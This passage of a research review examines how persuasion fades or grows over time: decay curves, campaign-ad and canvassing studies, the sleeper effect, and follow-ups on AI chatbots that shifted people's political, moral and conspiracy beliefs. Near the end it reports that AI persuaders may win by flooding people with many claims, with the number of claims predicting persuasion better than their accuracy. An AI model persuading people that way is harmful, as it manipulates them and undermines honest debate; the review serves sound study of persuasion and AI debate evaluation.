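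E(t) = E₀e^(−kt)

Here E₀ is the immediate effect, E(t) is the effect after time t, and k sets the speed of decay. The effect loses the same proportion of its remaining size in every equal period, and eventually almost nothing is left. A second curve falls to a floor:

E(t) = F + (E₀ − F)e^(−kt)

F is the part of the effect that never fades, while the rest, E₀ − F, decays. This shape would appear if some people stored a new opinion and others were only briefly swayed, or if everyone kept a little of the change.

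In the earlier road-charge example, the debate raised support by 12 points immediately, and the effect was down to 4 points after four weeks. Both curves can fit those two results exactly, but they differ after week four. The table gives the effect in percentage points, with a floor of 3 points chosen for illustration.

| | Immediately | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 12 | 4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
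| Floor of 3 points | 12 | 4 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

A researcher cannot tell from only one follow-up whether the remaining 4 points will last. A second follow-up can help, but only with a very large sample. Even with 2,000 people in each group, the margin of error on each effect is about 3 points, which is larger than the gap between the two forecasts at eight weeks.

### Television advertisements

Field experiments show that persuasion can disappear quickly. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) studied about $2 million of advertising for Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign for governor of Texas. They randomly assigned when the television ads started and how many ran in each of 18 media markets, and interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day.

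The advertisements raised Perry's standing by 4.73 percentage points in the weeks they aired, according to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL. They had almost no effect on opinion the following week (−0.17 points). Gerber and colleagues think this fits priming better than online processing. The main advertisement showed landscapes and ordinary Texans while Perry spoke of his pride in the state. It gave viewers little argument to remember, so the result may not apply to debates full of arguments.

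Hill and colleagues estimated the speed of decay more closely. They matched about 12,000 interviews from the 2000 presidential campaign with records of the advertisements run in each person's area. Half of an advertisement's effect disappeared in about four days, and between 5% and 10% remained after six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, half of the effect disappeared in only one to two days, and the researchers found no sign of a lasting effect, though few of those races had enough early advertising to reveal one.

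These figures depend on the choice of curve. For the presidential race, a constant-rate curve gave a half-life of 11 days, while a curve that drops steeply and then flattens gave two days. The steeper curve fitted slightly better. The study was also observational, so something other than advertising could have influenced the results. However, the advertisements had no detectable effect on people who said they never watched television news, which makes this less likely.

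The effects that were largest at first also faded fastest. A candidate who ran twice as many advertisements as the opponent had a same-day advantage of about 2.5 percentage points in the state and congressional races, but only 0.5 in the presidential race. Hill and colleagues suggest that people who care less about a contest are easier to sway and less likely to store a new opinion. If the same is true of debate judges, a large immediate swing may indicate low engagement and be a poor guide to what will last.

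Persuasion that fades quickly can still change decisions. In county results from the 2000 election, advertisements from the day before the vote had about 28 times as much impact per viewing as those from the previous six weeks. A debate verdict that takes effect immediately could likewise depend on persuasion that would have faded within a week.

### Conversations that lasted for months

Broockman and Kalla (2016) found much more durable effects in *Durably reducing transphobia*, an experiment in Miami with 501 people who answered the door to canvassers. The canvassers talked about either prejudice against transgender people or recycling, chosen at random. The conversations about prejudice lasted about ten minutes. Canvassers asked people to explain their views and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked people about a time when someone had judged them for being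 different, and encouraged them to see a parallel with transgender people's experiences.

The conversations raised warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a standard survey scale. People who had these conversations were still more accepting than the recycling group when surveyed three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later.

In the six-week survey, everyone also watched an advertisement attacking a law against discrimination. Support for the law fell in both groups, but it remained 0.40 points higher on a seven-point scale among people who had talked about prejudice. By three months, the advertisement's effect had disappeared, and support was still 0.30 points higher in the conversation group. That difference was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction and requires weaker evidence.

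Staff and volunteers from two LGBT organisations, the Los Angeles LGBT Center and SAVE in South Florida, held the conversations. They used techniques that earlier research had linked to effortful thinking, but Broockman and Kalla, who measured the effects, say they cannot be certain that such thinking explains why the effects lasted. Their later work complicates the explanation. One of three experiments in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) compared two kinds of doorstep conversation about unauthorised immigrants. Conversations that relied on arguments alone had no detectable effect. When canvassers also swapped personal stories with voters and listened without judging them, the conversations reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months. The effect was small (0.08 standard deviations).

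This is compatible with the elaboration likelihood model, since Petty and Cacioppo allow that people can elaborate on feelings and experiences as well as beliefs. But it means lasting persuasion need not come from a better argument. An AI debater that told a moving story about one night-shift worker might win a verdict that lasts longer than one won by an opponent with sound evidence about the whole city.

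### Restoring an effect with reminders

If forgetting causes persuasion to fade, a reminder should bring some of it back. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, which reports five experiments with 11,759 people. They studied psychological inoculation, which warns people that someone may try to mislead them and teaches them to spot the flaws in a weakened example.

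In the first experiment, some participants read a text that prepared them for false claims about the scientific consensus on climate change. They saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree either immediately, 8 days later or 29 days later, and then estimated how many scientists accept that humans are causing global warming. Compared with a control group, the text's protective effect was 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after 8 days and 0.28 after 29 days. If the effect had kept shrinking by the same proportion every 8 days, only about 0.07 would have remained after 29 days. The decay therefore seems to have slowed, although the 8-day estimate is too imprecise to rule out a constant rate.

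Another group read the text again after 8 days as a booster. At 29 days, their protection was 0.48 standard deviations. They remembered the text much better than people who had read it once, but were no more motivated to resist misinformation. Across the experiments, memory of the intervention was the best predictor of how long protection lasted. This supports the forgetting explanation, but the boosted group's advantage in protection over the single-reading group was not statistically significant.

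Boosters don't always help. In the second experiment, participants played a game in which they created and spread misinformation. Its initial effect, 0.78 standard deviations, was about as large as the text's, but after 9 days it had shrunk to 0.24 and was no longer significant. A booster game produced no detectable protection at 29 days. Playing the game was more active than reading the text, so active participation is not enough to make an effect last.

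### What a faded verdict can mean

If the debate's effect on support for the road charge has disappeared after a month, and the winning side had little besides polish, the delayed verdict is probably a better guide to what the judges think than the immediate one.

Alternatively, the winning side may have had good arguments that the judges forgot. In the climate experiment, participants became easier to mislead as the protection faded, so their later answers were worse than their earlier ones. Those answers can be checked against the scientific consensus. The road charge question has no such standard, so a return to the judges' starting point could mean either that a bad influence wore off or that they forgot good arguments.

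Group loyalty could also make persuasion fade. During the debate, a judge may consider the charge on its merits, then spend the next month among friends who oppose it. Kalla and Broockman note that people draw self-esteem from their political party and that admitting an error can threaten their self-image. The judge may return to the group's view without finding any fault in the arguments. A control group would not reveal this, because its members may have shared their friends' view all along.

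How quickly persuasion fades doesn't show whether the argument was good either. The elaboration likelihood model links quick fading to shallow thinking, but a judge may think shallowly about an excellent argument because they are tired or the subject is too technical. They might pick the stronger side because its speaker sounded expert, then abandon that verdict as the impression fades.

A reminder could help separate forgetting from the other explanations. Before asking for the delayed verdict, the researcher could show a random half of the judges a plain list of both sides' main points, without the original phrasing. If the debate's effect returns only among those judges, forgetting probably caused at least part of the loss. The control group would need the same split, because the list itself might persuade people who never saw the debate. If the list makes no difference, the judges may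 have found the arguments weak on reflection, or loyalty may be keeping them from acting on arguments they still remember.

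## Can an argument gain force during the wait?

Persuasion usually fades, but people sometimes find a message more convincing weeks later than they did at first. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. It occurs when a discounting cue, such as an unreliable source, leads people to give the message less weight at first. The effect is small and appears only under particular conditions. Those conditions resemble a debate in which one side makes a false claim and the other exposes it, so a delayed verdict could sometimes be worse than an immediate one.

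### The army film studies

During the Second World War, the US Army showed its soldiers a series of films called *Why We Fight*. The psychologists Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield measured soldiers' opinions either five days or nine weeks after a film, and compared them with the opinions of soldiers who had not seen it. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004), a review of the research that followed, reports that the gap between soldiers who had seen the film and those who had not was larger after nine weeks. Hovland and his colleagues published the result in 1949 and suggested, as one possible explanation, that people forget where they learned something sooner than they forget what they learned. If so, good arguments from a distrusted source would gain force as people forgot the source.

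Hovland and Weiss tested this explanation in 1951. Participants read messages on subjects such as atomic submarines and a steel shortage. The researchers attributed each message to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. Messages from trustworthy sources persuaded people more at first but then lost influence, while those from untrustworthy sources kept their influence or gained a little.

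However, most participants could still name the source at the follow-up. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed that people remember the source but stop connecting it with the message, a process called dissociation. A debate judge might still remember that one speaker invented a figure about bus times, but not think of this when asked about road charges.

The evidence against simple forgetting was weaker than it looked. Kumkale and Albarracín point out that Hovland and Weiss combined the memory results for all their topics, although at most two of the four topics showed even a marginal sleeper effect. Participants may have forgotten the source for just those topics.

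### A real rise or a narrowing gap

Only an absolute sleeper effect shows that an argument has gained force. In this effect, people who received a message they had reason to discount become more persuaded over time, and their opinions move further than those of a control group that received no message. A relative sleeper effect is a narrowing of the gap in influence between a trusted and a distrusted source, which can happen just because the trusted source loses influence.

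In *Source memory for advertisements*, participants rated product claims as less credible when they came from an advertisement than when they came from a trustworthy source. The gap was much smaller at a later test, but the average credibility rating had fallen, so the smaller gap is not evidence that people had come to believe the advertisements.

A rise in support can also be misleading if the message backfired at first. Suppose a clumsy argument for the road charge pushes support below the control group's level, and support later returns to that level. Support rose because the backlash faded, not because the argument persuaded anyone.

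For decades, researchers mostly found relative effects. Gillig and Greenwald ran seven tests with 656 people in the early 1970s and found no absolute rise. A 1973 review by Capon and Hulbert concluded the effect was so unreliable that researchers would do better to assume it did not exist.

### The conditions that produce a rise

Gruder and colleagues argued in 1978 that most of these experiments could not have detected an absolute effect. They set out four requirements for detecting one. The message must be persuasive by itself, and the discounting cue must cancel that persuasion at first. People must then stop connecting the cue with the message, and this must happen while the message still has some influence.

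Their main test used a 1,000-word article against the four-day working week. In some versions, an editor's note after the article told readers that its conclusion was false. In others, the article included overbearing phrases meant to make readers resist it. The table shows results from their second experiment, as calculated by Kumkale and Albarracín. The first column of figures compares readers' immediate opinions with those of people who had not read the article, and the second gives the change by the follow-up, both in standard deviations.

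| Reason to discount the article | Immediate persuasion | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Note calling the conclusion false | 0.40 | +0.05 |
| Overbearing phrases | 0.34 | +0.17 |
| Note restating the conclusion and calling it wrong | 0.15 | +0.23 |
| Overbearing phrases and a note restating the conclusion | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Overbearing phrases and a note not restating it | 0.07 | +0.44 |

Opinions rose most where the cue had cancelled nearly all the immediate persuasion, and only the last two rises were clearly above zero. Some of this pattern may be a statistical artefact, because both columns depend on the same immediate measurement. A group that happened to give low ratings at first would appear to have resisted the article and then been persuaded by it later.

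Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988) ran 17 experiments to find a dependable way of producing the sleeper effect, reported in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*. The first 16 used short messages, shown on a computer, about invented products and policy questions, and measured opinions within a single session. They included 26 tests of the effect, and only five found a significant rise. In four of those five, the discounting cue came after the message.

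The last experiment repeated Gruder and colleagues' procedure with the same article and their strongest cue, but placed the editor's note before the article for some students and after it for others. Six weeks later, the researchers reached 294 of the original 400 students by telephone. Among those who had read the full article and then the note, opposition to the four-day week began near the level of students who had not read the article and then rose significantly, but it did not rise among those who had seen the note first. Only 8.4% of the students correctly recalled what the note had said.

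Because order matters, Pratkanis and colleagues proposed a third explanation, which they call differential decay. In their account, the message and the cue push opinion in opposite directions, and both lose influence over time. A sleeper effect appears when the two are about equally strong at first, the cue's influence fades faster, and people store the message and the cue separately in memory. Someone who reads the warning first may argue with the article while reading it, and so remember the two together.

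Pratkanis and colleagues argue that dissociation cannot explain why order matters, because the link between the note and the article should weaken whichever comes first. They concede that it could explain this if a late cue is easier to separate from the message. Kumkale and Albarracín doubt that existing experiments can distinguish the explanations, because someone who fails to recall a cue may have lost the memory or may only be unable to retrieve it. In the eleven datasets that measured how many people remembered the cue, the sleeper effect was larger where fewer did, which is compatible with all three explanations.

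### How large the effect is

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. On average, people who received a discounting cue (a reason to doubt the message) became 0.08 standard deviations more favourable to the message over time, but people who received no message moved by the same amount. The influence of messages from trusted sources fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Overall, the results show a relative sleeper effect, in which discounted messages lose less influence than trusted ones, but no sign of an absolute one, in which discounted messages gain influence.

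Results varied widely around the average. When the cue came after the message and people were able and motivated to think about the arguments, persuasion rose by about 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.36), significantly more than in the no-message groups. On a question that divides people evenly, this is roughly like support rising from 50% to 60%. When the cue came first, persuasion did not rise significantly, even among people who were able and motivated to think about the message.

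The kind of cue also seemed to matter. Persuasion rose by 0.22 standard deviations when the cue was a statement that the message was false, but by only 0.02 when it was a distrusted source. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the statements always came after the message, while most of the distrusted sources came before it. When the distrusted source came after the message, the estimated rise was 0.09, not clearly different from zero.

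These figures depend heavily on one article. Ten data sets combined a late cue with a subject that affected the participants' lives, and eight of them used the article on the four-day week. Gruder and colleagues' other message, which opposed letting drivers turn right at a red light, produced no rise. Pratkanis and colleagues suggest that the four-day week article may be particularly well suited to producing the effect, so 0.25 is probably too high an estimate for an average message.

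### Weak arguments from trusted speakers

A trusted speaker can also gain influence during the wait. In *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017) reasoned that a weak argument could make people discount a credible speaker, but that the speaker's position would become more persuasive if people later forgot the argument and remembered the speaker.

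In their first experiment, 215 students read two advertisements for an invented party in a student election, one about its policies and one about its candidates. Some saw weak policies, such as installing cameras for checking the queue at the registrar's office, and candidates who were experienced politics and law students. Others saw strong policies, such as financial support for students with good marks, and candidates who were part-time students and had not chosen a subject. After giving their first opinion, the students answered questions about either the policies or the candidates. They gave their opinion again about 45 minutes later.

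Support for the party with weak policies and credible candidates rose by 0.40 points on an 11-point scale among students who had answered questions about the candidates, but did not rise among those who had answered questions about the policies. Support for the party with strong policies and less credible candidates rose by 0.55 points among students who had answered questions about the policies and fell by 0.53 among those who had answered questions about the candidates. In a second experiment, with 74 students, each party also gained support when students had concentrated on its better feature.

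In the third experiment, students in Turkey read three weak arguments for joining the European Union, attributed to a professor with relevant expertise. Those who first rated the professor's expertise and trustworthiness became 0.44 points more favourable over the following week. Views hardly changed among those who read the same text without rating the professor (0.02) or read nothing (−0.09). But the students had not fully discounted the message at the start, and the group that changed had only 40 people.

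These results suggest that asking judges how credible they found each debater could increase the later influence of a debater that sounded authoritative but argued badly. Researchers often want these ratings, but it would be safer to collect them from only a random half of the judges, or to wait until after the delayed verdict.

### When a rebuttal fades before the claim

Suppose that in the road-charge debate, the side in favour claims that a similar charge halved bus journey times in another city, and the opposing side then shows that the figure is false. Like the editor's note in Gruder and colleagues' experiments, the rebuttal follows a persuasive claim and gives a reason to reject it. If the rebuttal's influence fades first, the claim may regain some of its force.

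This is an inference from other kinds of persuasion, since no AI debate experiment has tested it. Differential decay gives it some theoretical support. If C is the initial influence of the claim, R is the initial influence of the rebuttal, and each fades at a constant rate, the combined effect after time t is:

E(t) = Ce^(−at) − Re^(−bt)

Here a and b are the rates at which the claim and the rebuttal lose influence. The table assumes that each starts with an influence of 12 percentage points, and that the claim's influence halves every four weeks while the rebuttal's halves every week. These rates are only for illustration.

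| Effect on support for the charge | Immediately | 1 week | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | +12 | +10.1 | +8.5 | +6.0 | +3.0 | +1.5 |
| Rebuttal | −12 | −6.0 | −3.0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined | 0 | +4.1 | +5.5 | +5.2 | +3.0 | +1.5 |

The false claim has no effect on the immediate verdict but adds more than 5 points of support two weeks later. The gain then shrinks as the claim itself fades, so a single follow-up at 12 weeks could miss most of it. Researchers can't calculate a retention ratio when the immediate effect is zero, so they would have to report the change in percentage points.

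Older research on opposing messages is consistent with this finding. Pratkanis and colleagues compare their results with those of a 1959 experiment by Miller and Campbell, in which people received two opposing messages in close succession. The second message influenced people's immediate opinions more, but the first had more influence later.

Research on misinformation uses similar reasoning. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies the sleeper effect to warning labels on fake news and suggests that a false story may regain credibility once people stop connecting it with the warning. *The continued influence effect and situation models* predicts that when people learn only afterwards how credible a source is, that knowledge will affect their immediate judgements but not those they make 45 minutes later.

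There are also reasons to doubt that rebutted claims recover. A judge has to compare a claim with its rebuttal to reach a verdict, and this may link the two in memory. In Albarracín and colleagues' second experiment, students who concentrated on the less credible candidates recalled the candidates and their strong policies about equally well, and the students' opinions stayed the same. Many debates also contain false or exaggerated claims from both sides. If each side's claims recovered by a similar amount, the average verdict would not change, although individual judges might still change their minds.

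A researcher could test the idea by randomly assigning judges to four versions of the session:

- the claim without the rebuttal
- the claim followed by the rebuttal
- a warning that the figure is false, followed by the claim
- no debate

The rest of the debate should be the same in the first three versions. Right after the debate, judges who heard the claim and then the rebuttal should support the charge about as much as the no-debate group does. There would be strong evidence for the inference if their support later rose by more than any rise in the no-debate group, while judges who heard the warning first showed no such rise. If support fell among judges who never heard the rebuttal and stayed level among those who did, the gap between the two groups would have narrowed without support rising in either.

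A reminder would help show why support had risen. Kelman and Hovland found in 1953 that the sleeper effect disappeared when they reminded people of the source at the follow-up. Before asking for the delayed verdict, the researcher could likewise remind a random half of each group that the bus figure was false. If the rise disappeared only among the judges who received the reminder, they had probably stopped taking the rebuttal into account during the wait. If it remained, they may have found other reasons to support the charge.

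The test would need far more people than most earlier studies, in which the typical group given a discounting cue had 27 people. It should also measure belief in the bus figure separately, because a judge may still reject the figure but keep the general impression that road charges help buses.

### A chatbot and moral judgements

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show persuasion growing without any rebuttal. In the experiment, 53 people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each act, they talked with an AI chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change their judgement, and for the other four it chatted about neutral subjects such as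 cats and dogs. Participants rated each act again straight after the conversation, and 47 of them returned about two weeks later to rate the acts once more.

The chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above 5, for strictness when it was below 5, and for one or the other at random when it was exactly 5. Both kinds of persuasion changed people's ratings, and Teng and colleagues report that the effects strengthened over the two weeks. They base this on standardised effect sizes, which compare the average change with how much ratings vary. For leniency, the effect size was 0.83 immediately and 1.05 at the follow-up.

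The ratings show no growth in persuasion during the wait. Among the 47 people who returned, average ratings of the acts for which the chatbot urged leniency were 7.48 before the conversation, 6.98 immediately afterwards and 6.81 at the follow-up. The further fall of 0.17 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.69), and ratings of acts that participants had not discussed fell by the same amount. After subtracting the change in ratings of undiscussed acts, the persuasive effect was 0.47 points both immediately after the conversation and at the follow-up, a retention ratio of 1. The comparison for strictness included only 26 people, and their change during the wait was not significant either.

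Even a ratio of 1 may be too high, because the chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and regression to the mean would move them the same way. Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking at undiscussed acts that people had first rated above 5. Those ratings hardly moved during the first session, when people could easily remember their answers, but fell significantly over the next two weeks. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same.

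Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. It also means that the undiscussed ratings partly caught up, so the difference the chatbot had made shrank. The study supports the claim that moral judgements can stay changed for two weeks after a short conversation, but it does not show that the persuasion grew, and some of it may have faded.

The chatbot had a less consistent effect on participants' ratings of how severely each person deserved to be punished, and its overall influence on those ratings was no longer detectable after two weeks.

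Any growth in persuasion in this experiment would not have been a sleeper effect, because participants had no particular reason to discount the chatbot's arguments. They rated the persuasive chatbot about as convincing as the neutral one, and nobody had argued against it.

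## How long do belief changes from conversations with AI last?

When a conversation with AI changes people's political views, most of the change disappears within weeks, but a small part can last for most of a year. Changes in belief about conspiracy theories have lasted better, at least over two months. In nearly all the experiments behind these findings, one AI system argued for one side, as in consultancy, and researchers asked the same people the question again later.

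### From one week to a little over a month

The shortest follow-ups cover one or two weeks, when most of the effect often remains. In Teng and colleagues' study, for example, the effect on participants' moral judgements had not clearly faded after two weeks.

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, followed people for longer. Participants discussed legal kidney markets or free trade with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The chatbot appealed to good consequences, moral duties or emotion, or told a story. Participants gave their views immediately afterward and again 1, 7 and 18 weeks later. All four approaches changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes remained after a week. At 7 and 18 weeks, only the changes from stories remained.

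This is consistent with Kalla and Broockman's doorstep experiments, in which exchanging personal stories had a lasting effect and arguments alone had no detectable one. It also means that the approach that persuades people most at first may not be the one whose effect lasts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, compared eight ways of instructing a model to persuade. Telling it to supply facts and evidence had the largest immediate effect, 27% larger than telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

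Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also measured how much of the effect remained after a month. Adults in the UK discussed political issues with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations shifted opinions 2.94 percentage points (41%) more than a 200-word message written by the same model, which implies an immediate effect of about 10 points. A month later, 36% of the effect of participants' first conversation and 42% of the effect of their second remained, or about 4 of the 10 points on average.

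A study of American support for Ukraine, *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found a larger effect, which also lasted a month. It randomly assigned 811 people to a chatbot that argued for a more moderate position or to one that confirmed their existing views. Polarisation was about 20 percentage points lower with the moderating chatbot. This difference probably overstates the moderating chatbot's effect, because the other chatbot may have pushed people further towards the extremes. That could also explain some of the difference that remained after a month.

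In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters' preferences 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to the American think tank AEI. Smithsonian magazine reports that the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters more than two points towards Trump. About a third of the change remained more than a month later.

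That third and the 36% to 42% are measured slightly differently. Lin and colleagues compared two chatbots arguing for opposite candidates, with no neutral group, and used the persistence coefficient instead of a retention ratio to estimate how much of the effect lasted. Even so, in both studies, somewhat more than half of the effect on political opinions was gone after a month.

### Conspiracy theories after one and two months

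Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) report the most durable result in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. An AI system then argued against those reasons, while people in the control group talked with it about an unrelated subject. Conversations about the theory lowered belief in it by about 20% on average, and the researchers found no sign that the effect had faded two months later.

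Later work on theories about recent events is less clear. Costello, Rabb and colleagues studied theories about two shootings, the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. In the follow-ups, they asked participants about new events, which tested whether the scepticism had spread to those events.

After the Trump shooting, 270 people who had believed a conspiracy theory returned two months later, just after a gunman made a second attempt on Trump's life. Among those who had talked with the debunking AI, the odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the second attempt were about half those in the comparison group. After the Kirk shooting, 872 believers returned a month later and answered questions about an attack on a church in Michigan. Belief in a conspiracy behind that attack was only 0.5 points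 lower among those who had talked with the AI than in the comparison group (95% confidence interval 3.3 lower to 2.4 higher).

Costello, Rabb and colleagues suggest that the second result may reflect how few people suspected a conspiracy behind the church attack. The first result is weaker because they did not preregister that study's analysis. Together, the two follow-ups give only modest support to the idea that debunking one conspiracy theory protects people against the next.

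### Five to ten months later

The longest follow-up appears in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. In three experiments, people exchanged typed messages with a persuader who argued for one of ten positions on UK policy. Some persuaders were AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The others were people, ranging from members of the public to professional canvassers and world-champion debaters. The researchers did not tell participants whether their persuader was an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

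The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Among people who initially opposed the persuader's position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group of human persuaders. These figures include people who would have changed their answer anyway, but a consultant that won over about half its opponents would seem very persuasive if a test measured opinions only right after the conversation.

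In September 2026 the researchers invited all 4,055 participants back, and 2,782 answered the same questions again, 5 to 10 months (typically 10) after their conversations. The table gives the effects in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the later ones. The last column is the retention ratio, and the last row is AI's effect minus the human persuaders' effect.

| | Immediately | 5 to 10 months later | Share left |
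|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |
| AI's lead over human persuaders | 5.6 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) | 27% |

Most of AI's effect had faded, but it was still distinguishable from zero, whereas the human persuaders' effect was not. AI remained more persuasive than people, although its lead had shrunk by nearly three-quarters.

The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, but they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the immediate effects, which left them less freedom to choose a flattering analysis. People who had talked with AI and people who had talked with a human returned at similar rates. AI kept its lead when the researchers reweighted the data to account for people who did not return, and when they made worst-case assumptions about those people.

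The size of the remaining effect is much less certain than its existence. Dividing the interval for AI's later effect by the immediate 12.9 points gives a retention ratio of about 3% to 26%. For human persuaders the range is wider, from -15% (a shift in the opposite direction) to 26%.

A fourth experiment measured behaviour. After talking with AI or a professional canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and could no longer detect an effect from either AI or the canvassers.

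The experiment was too small to show that changes in behaviour fade faster than changes in attitude. If AI's effect on donations had lasted as well as its effect on attitudes, it would have been about 3 pence at the follow-up. Even the immediate estimate had a margin of error of nearly 5 pence, and the follow-up had fewer people, so its margin was presumably larger. An effect of 3 pence could easily have gone undetected.

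### Polite answers and shallow thinking

Some participants in experiments give the answer they think the researcher wants, and others answer carelessly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that neither habit could easily produce an effect that lasts for months. Costello, Rabb and colleagues similarly argue that participants in their follow-ups are unlikely to have remembered, a month or two later, which answer they had thought would please the researchers.

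This argument holds up well for the 1.9 points that remained, but it does not apply to the 11 points that disappeared. Some of those points were probably real changes of mind that wore off, and others may have been politeness towards a persuader who had just spent a quarter of an hour on the subject. Both would produce the same drop, so a researcher who sees a verdict fade can't assume that the judge ever believed it. This is still partly good news for delayed re-judging, since a later verdict should contain less politeness than an immediate one.

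The follow-up also provides evidence on whether AI persuades by overwhelming people. In the first experiment, AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the champion debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Participants facing AI may have had less chance to think of objections. If so, the elaboration likelihood model predicts that AI's effects will fade faster than those of human persuaders.

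Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did not find that AI's effects faded faster than those of human persuaders. AI kept 14% of its effect, while the human persuaders kept 5%. This is only weak evidence against the idea that AI's persuasion was unusually shallow. If the human persuaders had kept a quarter of their effect, 1.8 points would have remained, which is within the margin of error. AI's effects could therefore have faded somewhat faster than theirs without the study detecting it.

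A less flattering possible explanation for the 14% is that AI persuades people by making many claims, and they remember few of them a month later. When the researchers limited an AI system to human-length messages at human typing speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and AI lost its immediate lead over the best-prepared debaters. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Forgetting most of the claims would produce roughly the observed pattern of a large immediate effect and a small remainder.

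### Why one constant rate does not fit

The one-month and ten-month results do not fit a single constant rate of decay. Suppose that 40% of an effect remains after one month, in line with Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, and that it goes on losing 60% of whatever is left every month. The share remaining after t months is then:

R(t) = 0.4^t

If the effect shrank to 40% of its size each month, about 0.01% of it would remain after ten months. An effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to roughly a thousandth of a point, but the later study found 1.9 points. Some of its participants had waited only five months, but even then only 1% of the effect would remain, or about 0.13 points.

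Suppose the belief change shrank by the same proportion each month and 14% of it remained after ten months. Then 82% should have remained after the first month, about twice what the one-month study found.

The obvious alternative is that decay is fast at first and then slows down. Two different curves with this shape pass through both results. One falls to a floor, here 14%:

R(t) = 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.302^t

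In the other, the effect keeps fading for ever but ever more slowly:

R(t) = e^(−0.916 × t^0.332)

The table shows the share of the immediate effect that each curve predicts.

| | 1 month | 2 months | 5 months | 10 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 40% | 16% | 1% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Fading to a floor | 40% | 22% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Ever slower fading | 40% | 32% | 21% | 14% | 7% |

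The curves differ most after two years. The existing follow-ups cannot distinguish between them, because many curves fit two data points.

The two points also come from different studies, which is a serious weakness. The one-month figure is for GPT-4o and a wide range of political issues, while the later one is for newer models and only ten policy positions, which champion debaters had picked because they expected to argue them persuasively. The studies also differed in who took part and who returned for the follow-up. The newer models' effects may have been more durable from the start.

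They would have had to be much more durable, though. Even if 70% of the effect had remained after a month, decay at a constant rate would leave less than 3% after ten months, just below the range that fits the later study. So the decay probably does slow down, but we can only guess at the exact shape of the slowdown. Re-asking randomly chosen groups after one, three and ten months in a single experiment would be far more conclusive than any comparison between studies.

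### Why factual beliefs may last longer than policy attitudes

The results so far suggest that persuasion lasts longer on questions of fact. For Corbett and Tangen's experiment on misconceptions about psychology, the table uses the comparison with a neutral AI conversation.

| Study | Subject | Wait | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | UK political issues | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
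| Lin and colleagues | US presidential candidates | Over 1 month | About a third |
| Corbett and Tangen | Misconceptions about psychology | 2 months | 57% |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | No detectable loss |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | UK policy positions | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The figure in the last row is low partly because of the long wait, since the two studies of factual beliefs stopped after two months. But the changes in political opinions had already faded more after one month than the changes in factual beliefs had after two.

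The political conversations also used facts, so the use of facts in the conspiracy conversations can't be the whole explanation. In Canada, Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot supporting the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people intending to vote for him by 7.2 points. When they told the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, the share rose by only 2.5 points.

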